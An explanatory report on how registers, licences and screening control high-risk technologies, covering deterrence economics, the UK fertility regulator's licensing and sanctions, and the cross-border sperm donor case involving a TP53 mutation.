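# Registration and licensing of high-risk technologies, and how well the rules are enforced

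## What registers, licences and screening do, and how to judge their enforcement

Registration and licensing are two of the main legal tools governments use to control technologies that can do serious harm. Registration requires people to tell an authority what they own or do, while licensing forbids an activity without the authority's permission. Governments use one or, often, both for cars, guns, medicines, nuclear reactors, fertility clinics, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and exports of advanced computer chips. More recently, lawmakers in China, the European Union and the United States have begun to write similar rules for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). How well these rules work depends a good deal on whether the authority can find the people who ignore them, and on what it then does to them.

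### Record, question, refuse, exclude

Most car owners have dealt with both registration and licensing. To register a car, the owner gives the authority her name, her address and the details of the vehicle. The authority enters these on a register, an official list of the people, sites, products or projects that a rule covers, and issues a number plate. A clerk may query an entry that looks wrong but normally cannot refuse it, even if the owner has a terrible accident record. The public benefits because the police can use the plate to trace a car to its owner, for example after a hit-and-run.

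Notification is a narrower duty, which is to tell the authority about a specific product or event by a deadline. In many countries, for example, someone who sells a car must report the sale, and the authority can then question the seller while the seller still remembers the details.

A driving licence works differently, because driving without one is illegal. The authority can refuse a licence to anyone who fails the test, attach conditions such as wearing glasses, suspend it or withdraw it. For decisions with more serious consequences, such as licensing fertility clinics in the United Kingdom, a committee called a licensing board may decide, usually based on inspectors' reports.

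Screening means checking people before letting them take part, and excluding those who fail. The eyesight test for new drivers is an example. Sometimes the law requires a private seller to do the screening. A car hire firm that must check a customer's driving licence before handing over the keys is carrying out a know-your-customer check.

Official names are a poor guide to which tool is in use. A better test is whether the authority can refuse approval. The United States "registers" pesticides, but only after officials have weighed each product's costs and benefits, so the registration is effectively a licence. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites this as one example of how the line between registration and licensing is often blurry.

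### Four steps, and how each one fails

Lawmakers first have to define whom the rule covers. They often set a threshold, a size or quantity above which the duty applies, and manufacturers then design products to fall just below it. Where the law is stricter on motorcycles of 50 cubic centimetres (cc) or more, for example, they sell many 49 cc mopeds. If the threshold is too high, the rule misses dangerous things, but if it is too low, the authority receives so many trivial entries that its staff may overlook the few that matter.

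Then the people covered by the definition have to come forward. The authority's files don't show who has failed to do so. Cars are an unusually easy case because any police officer can see a missing plate from the pavement, but laboratories and data centres don't carry plates.

The authority also has to check what people tell it. A register can look complete but still contain old addresses for owners who have moved and number plates that thieves have copied. Checking requires inspectors with a legal right to enter premises and enough technical knowledge to understand what they find there. This work is easy to overlook because filing a form takes little effort.

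The fourth and last step is to punish breaches. The sponsors of many clinical trials in the United States must report their results to a federal database, and they can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. Almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, yet Guha and colleagues recount that officials avoided punishing anyone. The definition was adequate and the breaches were visible, so enforcement failed only at this last step.

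Losses at each step compound. If a definition covers 90% of the risky sites, 80% of those register, and inspectors verify half of the entries, the authority has reliable information on only 36% of the risky sites, even though each step looks passable on its own.

### Counting those who stay away

Coverage is the share of those who should be on a register who are on it. It cannot be calculated from the register alone, because the register does not show how many should be on it. A register with 80 entries could cover almost all of 85 sites or a tenth of 800. A rise in entries may mean better compliance or more sites.

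The way round this is a second list that owes nothing to the first. Suppose that a register holds 80 sites and that researchers, working without sight of it, find 50 sites by other means. When they compare the lists, 40 of their 50 turn out to be on the register, which is 80%. If the researchers were as likely to come across an unregistered site as a registered one, their 50 are a fair sample, and the register should hold about 80% of all sites too. Eighty is 80% of 100, so there are about 100 sites. In symbols, let N be the true number of sites, n1 the number on the register, n2 the number on the second list and m the number on both. Then m / n2 should be roughly equal to n1 / N, and rearranging gives

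N = n1 × n2 / m = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100.

About 20 sites are therefore unregistered. The researchers have found ten of them, and the other ten or so are on neither list. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. With numbers this small, chance alone could shift the estimate by roughly ten sites in either direction.

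A bigger worry than chance is that the estimate assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a site no more or less likely to be on the other. Real lists often aren't independent. If the researchers work from planning permits and company websites, an operator open enough to register is also likely to have a permit and a website, while one who hides from the authority will also hide from the researchers. Suppose there are really 150 sites, and the researchers find half of the 80 registered ones but only one in seven of the 70 unregistered ones. They would find 40 registered and 10 unregistered sites, the same figures as above, and conclude that there are 100 sites and coverage of 80%. The true coverage would be 53%, and the researchers could not detect the mistake from the two lists alone.

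The estimate can also be too high. This happens if investigators deliberately search where the register is empty, because the overlap between the two lists shrinks. It also happens if a site appears under a company's name on one list and a landlord's on the other, and nobody matches the two entries. A third list from another source helps, because the different pairs of lists can then be compared. Still, where hiding is the most likely reason for being unregistered, it seems safest to treat the two-list estimate as a minimum.

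### When breaking the rule pays

Why would an operator stay away in the first place? The standard economic answer comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker set aside special theories of the criminal character and assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more out of it than out of their other options. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, reduce this to one inequality. A firm that weighs only money, and is indifferent to risk, breaks the rule if its gain G exceeds the penalty F multiplied by the probability p of having to pay it. To secure compliance the authority therefore needs p × F to be greater than G, or

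F > G / p.

The probability p is the chance that the authority both finds the breach and punishes it. In the example of the two lists, the researchers found about half of the unregistered sites. If an authority also finds half but penalises only one in five of the operators it finds, p is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A firm that saves 1 million by not registering will then comply only if the penalty is above 10 million. A fine of 5 million would be too low, because the firm would expect to lose only 500,000. If the authority penalised every operator it found, p would be 50% and any fine above 2 million would be enough.

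In theory, the cheapest policy for the state is to keep p low and make F very large, because inspectors cost money and a fine costs the state almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell derive this result for offenders who are indifferent to risk, then give reasons to doubt it in practice. The most important reason for registers is that nobody can pay more than they have. A shell company with assets of 4 million cannot lose more than 4 million, so if it stands to gain 1 million, no fine will deter it unless p is above 25%. Very heavy penalties can also make juries reluctant to convict and offenders more careful to hide, so raising F can lower p. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the punishment, though he could find no prominent theory that explained it.

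Economists do not always aim for full compliance. Polinsky and Shavell would set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, which lets a firm go ahead when its gain is larger than the harm it does. This is sensible for a minor pollutant but much less useful for a register, because the harm from one missing entry may be nothing or a disaster that the authority would otherwise have foreseen.

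F can also be exclusion from a market. A firm that loses its licence, or the right to sell in a country, loses the profit it would have made there. Suppose a statute caps the fine at 2 million and the market is worth 15 million in profit to the firm. At a p of 10%, the expected cost is 200,000 for the fine and 1.5 million for exclusion, so only exclusion outweighs a gain of 1 million. Exclusion also works against firms whose money is abroad, since the authority does not have to collect anything, but it does not affect a firm that sells nothing in that market.

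Many firms comply even when breaking the rules would be more profitable. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that a company is a collection of people with different motives. Some care about profit, and others about their professional standing or about being law-abiding. Braithwaite saw safety directors at coal mines and directors of nursing take inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. Nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia rarely passed without a tip-off of this kind. Professional duty therefore leads people to comply and also raises p for colleagues who do not. Bad publicity also encourages compliance, because it harms firms and, on Ayres and Braithwaite's account, teaches people what counts as wrong.

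An OECD paper on non-compliance lists several causes: failure to understand the law, loss of belief in it, unfair procedure, the cost of complying and failures of deterrence. Larger fines will not lead an operator to register if they don't know the register exists.

### Sanctions that escalate

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a graduated scale of enforcement, drawn as a pyramid. At the base, inspectors try persuasion. If that fails, the authority sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. Near the top it suspends the licence or shuts the plant, and at the very top it revokes the licence permanently. Most cases should end near the bottom. The regulator follows the game-theory strategy of tit-for-tat. It cooperates first, punishes cheating, and forgives a firm that goes back to cooperating.

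Much of their argument concerns agencies that have only one drastic power. Taking a television station off the air is so extreme that it is hardly ever politically possible, and the station knows this. In the inequality above, a revocation that would cost a firm 50 million but is used for one breach in a thousand has an expected cost of 50,000, while a fine of 2 million for one breach in ten has an expected cost of 200,000. The fine deters more because firms believe it will be used. Intermediate sanctions also discourage delay. A firm can gain by stalling and haggling if the penalty stays the same, but it gains much less if fines and inspections increase while it waits.

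The scale covers only firms that the authority already knows about, and it needs inspectors who can be sent where the problems are. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes a government department whose inflexible deployment of staff made its inspections hard to adjust. Escalation also takes time, and it suits repeated small breaches better than a single breach that does irreversible damage. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that some offenders will not respond to incentives and that the law must be able to stop them outright.

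It is also hard to tell from outside whether such a scale is working. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had huge powers, such as closing a business or halting production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that having such powers lets a regulator rely on gentler methods. They may be right, but an agency might revoke no licences either because its industry obeys the rules or because it has stopped trying to enforce them, and the number of revocations can't distinguish the two. The number of penalties also changes with politics. The American workplace safety agency imposed four penalties well above $100,000 under President Carter, none above that level in President Reagan's first term and 57 in his second.

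### Whose side the regulator is on

The less innocent explanation for a quiet agency is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit". Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket treats his sentence about industry benefit as the main example of his overclaiming.

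The weaker claim that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms is easier to defend. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts it, according to the summary of his views in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving to American regulators that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it far more easily than a small one. The banking reforms of 2010 also drove many smaller banks out of business. Licences are more likely than simple registration to favour large firms, because they cost more to obtain and because firms have more reason to lobby an official who can refuse applicants.

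Ayres and Braithwaite's own approach increases the danger, because inspectors who cooperate with the same managers year after year may come to share their views. Their remedy is to involve a third party, such as a trade union or a citizens' group. In *Responsive Regulation*, a later summary on his website, Braithwaite says that without one, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, reach a similar view from British experience with medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They say that mature regimes have several independent institutions that hold each other to account, and that regulators or independent bodies, rather than firms, should lead in developing the tests. The simplest way to involve third parties in enforcing a register is to publish it, so that neighbours, rivals and journalists can notice if a site is missing.

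## Fertility clinics in the United Kingdom: licences, inspections and a central register

British fertility clinics have worked under a licensing law since 1991, so there is a long record of what happens when a government uses most of the tools described above at once. A single regulator licenses and inspects the clinics, keeps a register of their treatments and collects reports of their mistakes. It also publishes its inspection reports, decisions and board papers, so outsiders can check much of what it claims.

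### From a voluntary scheme to the 1990 Act

In 1978 a woman in Oldham gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an embryologist fertilises an egg in a laboratory and a doctor places the embryo in the womb. No British law covered what laboratories could do with human embryos. The government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice, and in its 1984 report the committee recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research.

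Parliament took six years to act. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which visited clinics and approved their work but had no legal power to close those that ignored it. Many scientists still wanted a law, because a bill to ban embryo research had won wide support in the House of Commons in 1985 before it ran out of time, and licensing looked like the best way to keep the research legal.

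The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or store human embryos outside the body without a licence. It also set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to grant the licences. Nine of the HFEA's 14 board members are lay people, so members of the professions are in the minority.

### One clinic's route to a licence

King's Fertility – Harley Street, in London, got its first licence on 12 May 2026, according to the HFEA's *Latest decisions on clinics*, a running list of committee rulings. A new clinic has to have a "person responsible", a named individual with the overall legal duty to ensure that the clinic complies with the Act. The HFEA has to approve any later change of person responsible, and it approved 34 in 2025. One person, usually with a professional reputation to lose, therefore has to answer the inspectors' questions and can't pass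 them to another department.

Inspectors then read the clinic's documents and its patients' feedback, plan the inspection around whatever looks worrying, visit the site and write a report. After that, the law requires an inspection at least every two years. The schedule leaves a little room for judgement. In February 2026 a panel let the HFEA skip a routine visit to Orian Gametes, a storage company that had not yet begun any licensed work, because the next inspection would still fall within the two years.

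Each inspector looks after a portfolio of clinics and gets to know them. The HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) presents this as a strength, and it probably is one, since an inspector who knows a clinic will notice when it gets worse. But familiarity can also lead to regulatory capture. To guard against this, the HFEA reshuffles the portfolios every few years and doesn't let inspectors decide on licences.

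Three bodies make licensing decisions. A Licensing Officer approves simple changes, such as a new address. The Executive Licensing Panel, made up of three staff members from a pool of nine, considers routine inspection reports. Complicated cases and very serious incidents go to the Licence Committee, which is made up of board members. It has a lay chair and, according to the HFEA's *State of the fertility sector 2023/2024*, a legal adviser always attends. The committee considered only 22 of the 305 licensing items in 2025. On average, a clinic waited 60 working days between its inspection and the decision in 2025/26, against a target of 80. A clinic that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of seven outsiders, and then to a second committee. No clinic appealed in 2025.

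The length of the licence depends largely on a risk score. Under the HFEA's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy*, inspectors rate the likelihood of a problem from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and its impact from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiply the two. Suppose a clinic has lost the consent forms that make a patient's partner a legal parent. The policy classes this as a major impact (4) because the couple may need a court order to put it right. If the inspectors think it might happen again, the likelihood is 3 and the score is 12.

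| Risk score | Usual response | Licence the inspectors recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Advice, with a reasonable deadline | Four years |
| 5–9 | Closer scrutiny or a shorter deadline | Three or four years |
| 10–12 | Urgent steps, such as a warning letter or an extra inspection | Two years |
| 15–16 | Immediate steps of the same kinds | One year |
| 20–25 | Refusal, suspension or revocation | None |

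Inspectors can then lower the score for an apology to the patients and a prompt repair, or raise it for hiding an incident or misleading inspectors. So the clinic with the lost forms would probably get a two-year licence, perhaps with conditions, but it could do better if the person responsible had already found and fixed the fault.

Licences last up to four years for treatment and three for research. At the end of 2025, 134 centres held 142 licences, according to the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026), a set of board papers. Of the 117 licences for treatment or storage, 101 ran for the full four years. Six of the shorter licences belonged to new clinics, which usually start with two years, as King's Fertility – Harley Street did. The other ten belonged to clinics whose compliance had concerned the HFEA. The HFEA publishes these decisions, so a short licence is also a rough public sign of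 how it rates a clinic.

Some procedures require authorisation beyond a clinic's licence. A clinic can test embryos for an inherited disease, for example, only if the Statutory Approvals Committee has authorised testing for that disease. The committee considered 57 such items in 2025 and approved 96% of them, and its list now includes about 2,000 conditions. The high approval rate could mean that clinics apply only when they have a good case, or that the committee is generous. The committee does refuse some requests, including one in December 2025 to test for a hereditary anaemia.

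### Treatment data, fees and audits

A licensed clinic must send details of its treatments to the HFEA's central register, which covers donors, treatments and the children born as a result. People conceived with donated eggs or sperm can use the register to learn about their donors, and the HFEA needs it to apply the limit on how many families one donor can help create. The HFEA dealt with 1,698 requests for information from donors, donor-conceived people and parents in 2025-2026, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026).

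The HFEA also bills clinics for the treatments they report. For the year from April 2026, the board set a fee of £115 for each chargeable IVF treatment, subject to Treasury approval. Licence and treatment fees, with some bank interest, made up about 85% of the HFEA's funding in 2025/26, and a government grant made up the rest. In 2024/25 the grant was £410,000 and operating income was about £7 million, so the share from fees was close to 95%. The share fell mostly because the government paid about £740,000 towards new computer systems. The HFEA is cheap to run. Its operating income in 2024/25 was about £70 for each of the roughly 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage and donation that year.

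Because the HFEA charges clinics for each treatment, its income drops when they are less busy, even though it must carry out the same number of inspections. This happened in 2025/26, when it ran a deficit, and it is now working on a steadier fee system. Clinics also save £115 for each treatment they leave out of the register. Few would risk their licence for that amount, but the HFEA still has to check.

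The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) audits clinics by comparing their internal records with what they have submitted. According to its *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 11 March 2026* (2026), staff made 12 planned audits in a year and found errors, including missing treatments. At that rate, auditing every treatment and storage centre would take about ten years.

The register can miss treatments even when it covers every clinic, and the gaps are larger than the audits suggest. A few clinics still had chargeable treatments to submit from September 2021 to March 2026, so the HFEA sent them estimated bills based on their activity in 2020/21. It was still waiting for their data, even though it knew which clinics they were and had the power to close them.

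Home DNA tests now provide an unplanned, almost independent check on the register. A donor-conceived person can compare the HFEA's answer with the relatives that a testing company finds, and some older entries have turned out to contain errors. The HFEA lists this among its main risks and goes back to the clinics and the donor bank to check their records. The testing company's database covers only people who choose to take a test.

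### What the inspections and incident reports show

The HFEA carried out 88 inspections in 2024/25, down from 104 the year before, because clinics' licence dates had shifted during the pandemic. Inspectors found 131 breaches of the Act, the licence conditions or the code of practice, down from 226. They graded six as critical, the same number as the year before, and 63 as major. About a third of the treatment and storage clinics they visited had no breaches.

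Fewer inspections explain only roughly 35 of the drop of 95 in non-compliances, although the HFEA attributes the fall "in large part" to them. At the previous year's rate of about 2.2 non-compliances per inspection, inspectors would have found about 190 in 88 inspections. The rest of the drop, about 60, came from inspectors finding fewer on each visit. Clinics may have improved, but one year's fall is weak evidence of a trend. A clinic's regular inspections can also be two years apart, so the two years' figures come largely from different clinics.

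Some breaches that look like paperwork have serious results. For example, keeping eggs, sperm or embryos in storage after the patient's consent has run out is a major non-compliance. From 2019 the HFEA read the law generously and allowed storage to continue in some of these cases, so that patients would not need to go to court. Then 15 sets of patients brought a case, and in early 2026 the High Court made it clear that this reading was wrong. Every patient with a gap in consent now needs a court declaration, so patients have to go to court over a clinic's mistake.

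The law also requires clinics to tell the HFEA about incidents when they identify them, as the HFEA's *Quality and methodology report* explains. Clinics reported 792 incidents in 2024/25, up 36% from 581. The rise could mean that more incidents happened, that clinics reported a larger share of them, or both. If there had been 1,000 incidents in both years, for example, the share reported would have improved from 58% to 79%.

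The grades help to tell the two explanations apart, since a serious incident is much harder to keep quiet than a misdirected email. The most serious incidents, grade A, fell from one to none. Grade B rose by about 11%, to 224, and grade C, the mildest, rose by 53%, to 443. The remaining reports were near misses or still had no grade. Better reporting would produce roughly this pattern, and clinics had a reason to take more care, because the HFEA had circulated lessons from bad incidents at two of them the year before. The pattern isn't proof, though, because grade C incidents in the laboratory more than doubled, and busier or sloppier laboratories could also have caused that.

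Another 42 clinics reported no incidents. Some of these are small, but the HFEA warns that a lack of reports does not mean a clinic is safe. It also treats failure to report as an aggravating factor when it scores a clinic's risk, so clinics are usually better off reporting incidents.

In 2025/26 the HFEA carried out 92 inspections and handled 1,064 incident reports, including near misses. The comparable figure for 2024/25, from the same table, is 929, so reports rose again, by about 15%. The 792 above was evidently counted on a different basis. Patients' complaints about clinics also rose, from 56 to 89, and the HFEA investigated 13 allegations from whistleblowers. Inspectors leave leaflets in clinics telling staff how to raise concerns. These channels matter because they don't depend on the person responsible being honest.

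### From informal advice to suspension

The HFEA starts with mild sanctions. An inspector tells the person responsible what is wrong and sets a deadline for fixing it, or asks for regular progress reports. If this is not enough, the HFEA can call the person responsible to a formal meeting, ask for a voluntary undertaking, commission an independent review, send a warning letter or carry out extra inspections, with or without notice. It can also report a doctor to the medical profession's regulator, decide that the person responsible is unsuitable, or recommend that a committee attach conditions to the licence.

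The most severe licensing sanctions are refusal, suspension and revocation. Inspectors can recommend these only after a review by senior colleagues, and usually only after talking to the clinic has failed. However, a committee can suspend a licence immediately. If inspectors suspect a crime, the chief executive consults the chair and decides whether to call the police or ask a magistrate for a search warrant. Creating or storing embryos without a licence is punishable by up to two years in prison.

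The HFEA did not suspend a licence or revoke one against a clinic's wishes in 2025. As with the "benign big guns" in Australia, this could be a good or a bad sign, but there is a little more evidence here. The HFEA had suspended a clinic's licence the year before and was keeping other clinics on short licences.

The suspended clinic was Homerton Fertility Centre, in east London. It had reported problems with freezing embryos, and BioNews' *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident* counts one grade A and two grade B incidents before the HFEA suspended its licence in March 2024. The clinic made changes, and the suspension ended that August. In January 2026 the Licence Committee gave it a new three-year licence, one year short of the maximum. The committee's chair told the board that this "illustrated a regulatory system working well". It is a good example of a regulator forgiving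 a clinic that has improved, but the HFEA acted after the incidents, and patients cannot always replace an embryo.

Suspending a clinic creates a problem for patients who are halfway through treatment or have embryos in its freezers. The HFEA can deal with this by issuing special directions, which are legal orders that allow a particular clinic to carry on with specified activities. At Homerton it used them alongside the suspension so that some work could continue. It also uses them to keep a clinic open while a committee reaches a decision. St Jude's Women's Hospital received special directions in August 2025. The committee postponed its decision on renewal in September, and the clinic received new directions for six months in January 2026.

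Without these orders, suspension would mean abandoning every patient at once, and the HFEA would be very reluctant to use it. An official review seems to have found such hesitation. BioEdge's *Fertility watchdog slated for inaction over poorly run clinics* quotes its finding of "a reluctance to utilise the full spectrum of sanctions", for fear of reducing the supply of treatment. The review also criticised the HFEA for planning most of its inspections in advance, and urged it to revoke licences where necessary.

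The date of the review is uncertain. The HFEA mentions a 2023 Public Body Review that assessed its whole inspection regime, but nothing firmly links the quotation to that review, and the criticism may be much older. The suspension of Homerton shows that the HFEA will now use at least one of its strongest powers, but there is less evidence about surprise visits. Of the 55 interim inspections in 2024/25, the HFEA lists five as unannounced visits focused on particular concerns, one as announced and one as made at short notice. It doesn't specify how much warning clinics had of the other 48.

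### The missing fine

The HFEA cannot fine anyone, and it complains that it has few sanctions between a warning and a suspension. Its licensing summary for 2025 refers to "the absence of a proportionate range of sanctions" and describes how the Licence Committee works without one. The committee asked for more frequent inspections at a very small number of clinics, mostly because of staffing or leadership concerns. Three times it delayed a renewal until the clinic had fixed its problems, so that it could base the length of the new licence on the result.

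These are sensible improvisations, and with short licences and conditions they fill part of the gap. They all take up a clinic's time and embarrass it, but don't cost it much money. The penalty F in the previous section's inequality is therefore either quite small or the loss of most of the business. A clinic that cares about its reputation will respond to the small penalty, but one that cares only about profit can ignore it until the HFEA is ready to use the large one.

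In 2023 the HFEA consulted on changes to the 1990 Act, and then asked the government for a wider range of powers, including the power to impose fines. Early in 2026 the health department's chief scientific adviser accepted that the law needed reform and promised to consider how to take the proposals forward. In June 2026 the HFEA reported that the reform had made no progress during the year.

Fines might help in the private sector. Private owners run 71 of the 107 treatment clinics, and 49 of those belong to groups whose finances a fine could affect and who have the means to prevent another breach. Most of the other clinics are part of the National Health Service, where a fine would move public money from a hospital to the Treasury and could leave less for patients. Fines could also make incidents harder to detect, because the HFEA learns about many of them from clinics' own reports, and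 a clinic that expected a fine for each one would report fewer.

The case for fines is probably strongest for administrative breaches. Some clinics are slow to answer when the HFEA asks them to confirm a donor's details, which keeps donor-conceived people waiting, and a few still owe data from as far back as 2021. Closing a clinic over an unanswered request would be disproportionate. A modest daily fine would suit such breaches well, and would not punish clinics for admitting mistakes.

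### Outside the licensed clinics

Everything so far concerns clinics that the HFEA knows about. An unlicensed IVF laboratory would be hard to hide, because it would need embryologists, prescription drugs and a stream of patients, and any patient could check the HFEA's website and find that it wasn't listed. The HFEA therefore probably covers nearly all laboratories, though this is inferred rather than counted.

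Only the core of fertility treatment, such as creating and storing embryos, needs a licence. A company can sell consultations, scans, counselling and consent forms through an app, and send its customers to a licensed clinic for the rest, without needing a licence itself. One such "virtual clinic", Apricity, closed in December 2024, and some of its patients reported losing thousands of pounds. The regulator, the HFEA, could take no action against the company and could do very little for the patients. Many of them may have assumed that Apricity was a regulated clinic, and they could not easily tell that it was not.

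Sperm is much easier to supply without a laboratory. In September 2010 a jury at Southwark Crown Court convicted Ricky Gage and Nigel Woodforth of procuring sperm without a licence. They had run an internet business from Reading that matched women with donors and sent fresh sperm to the women's homes by courier. Several hundred women had signed up. The business was hard to hide because it needed a public website to attract customers, and anyone who found the site could report it. Its payments and courier deliveries also left records, and every customer was a possible witness.

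Donors and women now often arrange informal donation without a company, finding each other through social media groups. A man who hands over his sperm at a woman's home does not need a licence. There is nobody to inspect, and no register covers these donations, so there is no reliable count of donors or children. The HFEA can only advise people that a licensed clinic is always safer.

When these arrangements come to light, it is often because something has gone wrong between the adults. In 2025 a family court judge in Wales publicly named Robert Albon so that other women would know about him. Albon offers his sperm online as "Joe Donor" and claims to have fathered more than 180 children. He had gone to court himself in a dispute with a couple over a child conceived with his sperm.

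## Sperm donors across borders: screening and family limits that stop at the frontier

A man can also father a very large number of children through licensed clinics. Frozen sperm is easy to ship, and two Danish companies, European Sperm Bank and Cryos, sell it to clinics across Europe. Most European countries limit how many children one donor may father or how many families may use his sperm, but no limit covers the whole continent. Belgian clinics get about 85% of their sperm from foreign banks, according to The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* (2026). Enforcing Belgium's limit therefore depends partly on companies that Belgian inspectors don't supervise.

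### What screening can and cannot find

Sperm banks turn away most applicants. In *Response from ESB to the submission from DR and associated news outlets* (2025), a letter to journalists, European Sperm Bank says it approves about 5% of applicants. A doctor assesses the man's health and family history, and laboratories test him for infections and some inherited diseases. According to the Danish Patient Safety Authority's *Regulation of sperm donation in Denmark*, Danish rules require tests for diseases common in the donor's ethnic background, but not for every known genetic disease.

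Belgian clinics also screen for common recessive conditions, in which a child falls ill only if both parents pass on a faulty copy of the same gene. A donor with one faulty copy is healthy and may have no sick relatives, so a genetic test can detect a risk that doesn't show in his family history.

Sperm banks don't routinely look for very rare variants. Even sequencing all the DNA in a donor's blood would miss a mutation present only in some of his sperm, which geneticists call gonadal mosaicism. The donor is healthy, and he can have many healthy children before one inherits the mutation.

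No test can rule out every disease, so a limit on the number of families per donor restricts how many children can inherit an undetected fault. *When sperm crosses borders, national safeguards fall short* (Vardanega, 2026) describes two other common reasons for limits: children may be distressed to discover dozens of half-siblings, and close relatives may start a relationship without knowing they are related.

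The risk of accidental relationships would justify only a loose limit by itself. European Sperm Bank cites an American professional standard of 25 families per 800,000 inhabitants. In the European Union, which has roughly 450 million people, that standard would allow one donor about 14,000 families. European countries' much lower limits therefore make sense only if lawmakers also care about disease or the children's experience.

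### Four national limits

| Country | Limit per donor | Who keeps count |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 10 families | The HFEA, from its central register |
| Denmark | 12 families since 2013; before that, a recommended 25 | Sperm banks, with spot checks by the Danish Patient Safety Authority |
| Belgium | 6 women | Clinics, with a central register since 2024 |
| Netherlands | 12 families; formerly 25 children | Clinics, with a central register since 2025 |

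These limits use different units, which affects how to read the number of children per donor. HFEA figures in Diena.lt's *Šokiruojantys skaičiai* show that 1,569 donors each have at least 12 children, and at least 23,036 in total, an average of almost 15. Most may well have kept to ten families, because a family can have several children by the same donor. An HFEA director says that breaches are rare and usually small. This is plausible, since the HFEA's register covers every licensed clinic in the country, but the figures exclude children conceived abroad.

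A sperm bank can therefore respect every national limit and still supply many families. If one donor reaches the limit in all four countries in the table, he has helped 40 families, and the bank can still sell his sperm in a fifth country.

Patients cross borders too. A French woman who has treatment in Belgium counts towards Belgium's limit of six per donor. The Danish authorities report resident and visiting women separately, and the known breaches concern Danish families, so Denmark's limit of 12 does not seem to cover visitors. The HFEA also does not count British families who travelled to Denmark for treatment.

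Even within one country, banks and clinics have to coordinate to keep count. A bank knows how many straws of sperm it has sold but not how many women became pregnant, and each clinic knows only about its own patients. If the sixth place is free and two clinics start treatment on the same day, both may believe they are within the limit. European Sperm Bank now requires clinics in several countries to reserve a "pregnancy slot", which reduces this problem as long as the clinics report their results.

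### One donor, 67 clinics

In December 2025 a group of European public broadcasters reported on a Danish man who began donating sperm as a student in 2005. According to EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025), European Sperm Bank supplied his sperm to 67 clinics in 14 countries, and he fathered at least 197 children. Some of his sperm carried a mutation in TP53, a gene that normally protects the body against tumours. Children who inherit the mutation have Li-Fraumeni syndrome, which gives them a lifetime cancer risk of up to 90%. Several of his children who inherited it have died.

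The reporters compiled their total from freedom of information requests and interviews because the bank refused to give them a figure. The total was bound to be too low. Greece, for example, did not answer their requests, and SDNA's *Γενετιστής εξηγεί* later reported 18 children in 11 families there. By September 2026, the Danish broadcaster DR had counted at least 210 children, according to B.T.'s *Styrelse ser risiko for fejl i sager om sygdomme hos sæddonorer* (2026).

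Nobody knows how many of them carry the mutation. The Danish authority estimates that about 11% to 19% of the sperm was affected, which would mean between 23 and 40 of 210 children. Doctors had found 23 carriers (34%) among the first 67 children they knew of, according to Euronews (2025). That share is probably high because sick children came to the doctors' attention first. In Spain, 3 of 25 tested children (12%) were positive, which is within the Danish range.

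RNZ's *Nearly 200 children conceived from sperm donor with increased cancer risk* (2025) reports that the bank first learned of a child with the mutation in April 2020. It quarantined the sperm and tested it for that mutation. The result was negative and the donor was healthy, so under Danish rules the risk of a second case counted as below 1% and the bank could sell his sperm again. In 2023 the bank learned of another child with the mutation. A more specialised test then found the mosaicism, and the bank permanently blocked the donor that autumn.

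Families depended on several organisations to pass on the warning. The bank told the authorities and the clinics, a European alert system for tissues and cells relayed it between countries, and the clinics were supposed to tell their patients. One French mother heard only in June 2025. Her Belgian clinic said it had lost her file when it changed computer systems. A Danish mother learned about the mutation from another parent, and when she asked an online group of 16 parents, about half had received no official notice.

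Doctors were also slow to connect the cases. Cancer specialists from several countries realised only at a meeting in 2024 that their patients had the same biological father, according to DW's *Sperm bank sold man's cancer-linked genes across Europe* (2025).

Clinics used the donor's sperm well beyond several national limits. In Belgium 38 women had 53 children, although the law allows six women per donor. Spanish clinics used it to conceive 35 children, against a limit of six. In Denmark at least 33 resident families used it, when the non-binding recommended maximum was 25. Danish clinics used it to conceive 99 children in all, about half of them for women who lived abroad.

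In Belgium, eleven clinics used the sperm, and inspectors found that one had broken the limit on its own by treating nine women. The other ten treated 29 women between them, or about three each, and each could conclude from its own records that it was obeying the law.

### What a better test or a register would have changed

Standard screening could not have found the mutation in 2005. In 2020, however, the bank had a specific reason to look for it, and a more sensitive test might have ended sales and warned families three years earlier. Early warning matters because regular scans can find these cancers while doctors can still treat them. European Sperm Bank says that it followed the rules and that one report gave no medical reason for further tests. If so, the rules made it too easy to accept a negative result from a donor with so many children.

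Belgian clinics used the sperm between 2007 and 2017, so only an effective family limit could have reduced the number of children conceived there. If a Belgian register had limited the donor to six mothers instead of 38, about eight children would have been exposed rather than 53, assuming the same average of 1.4 children per mother.

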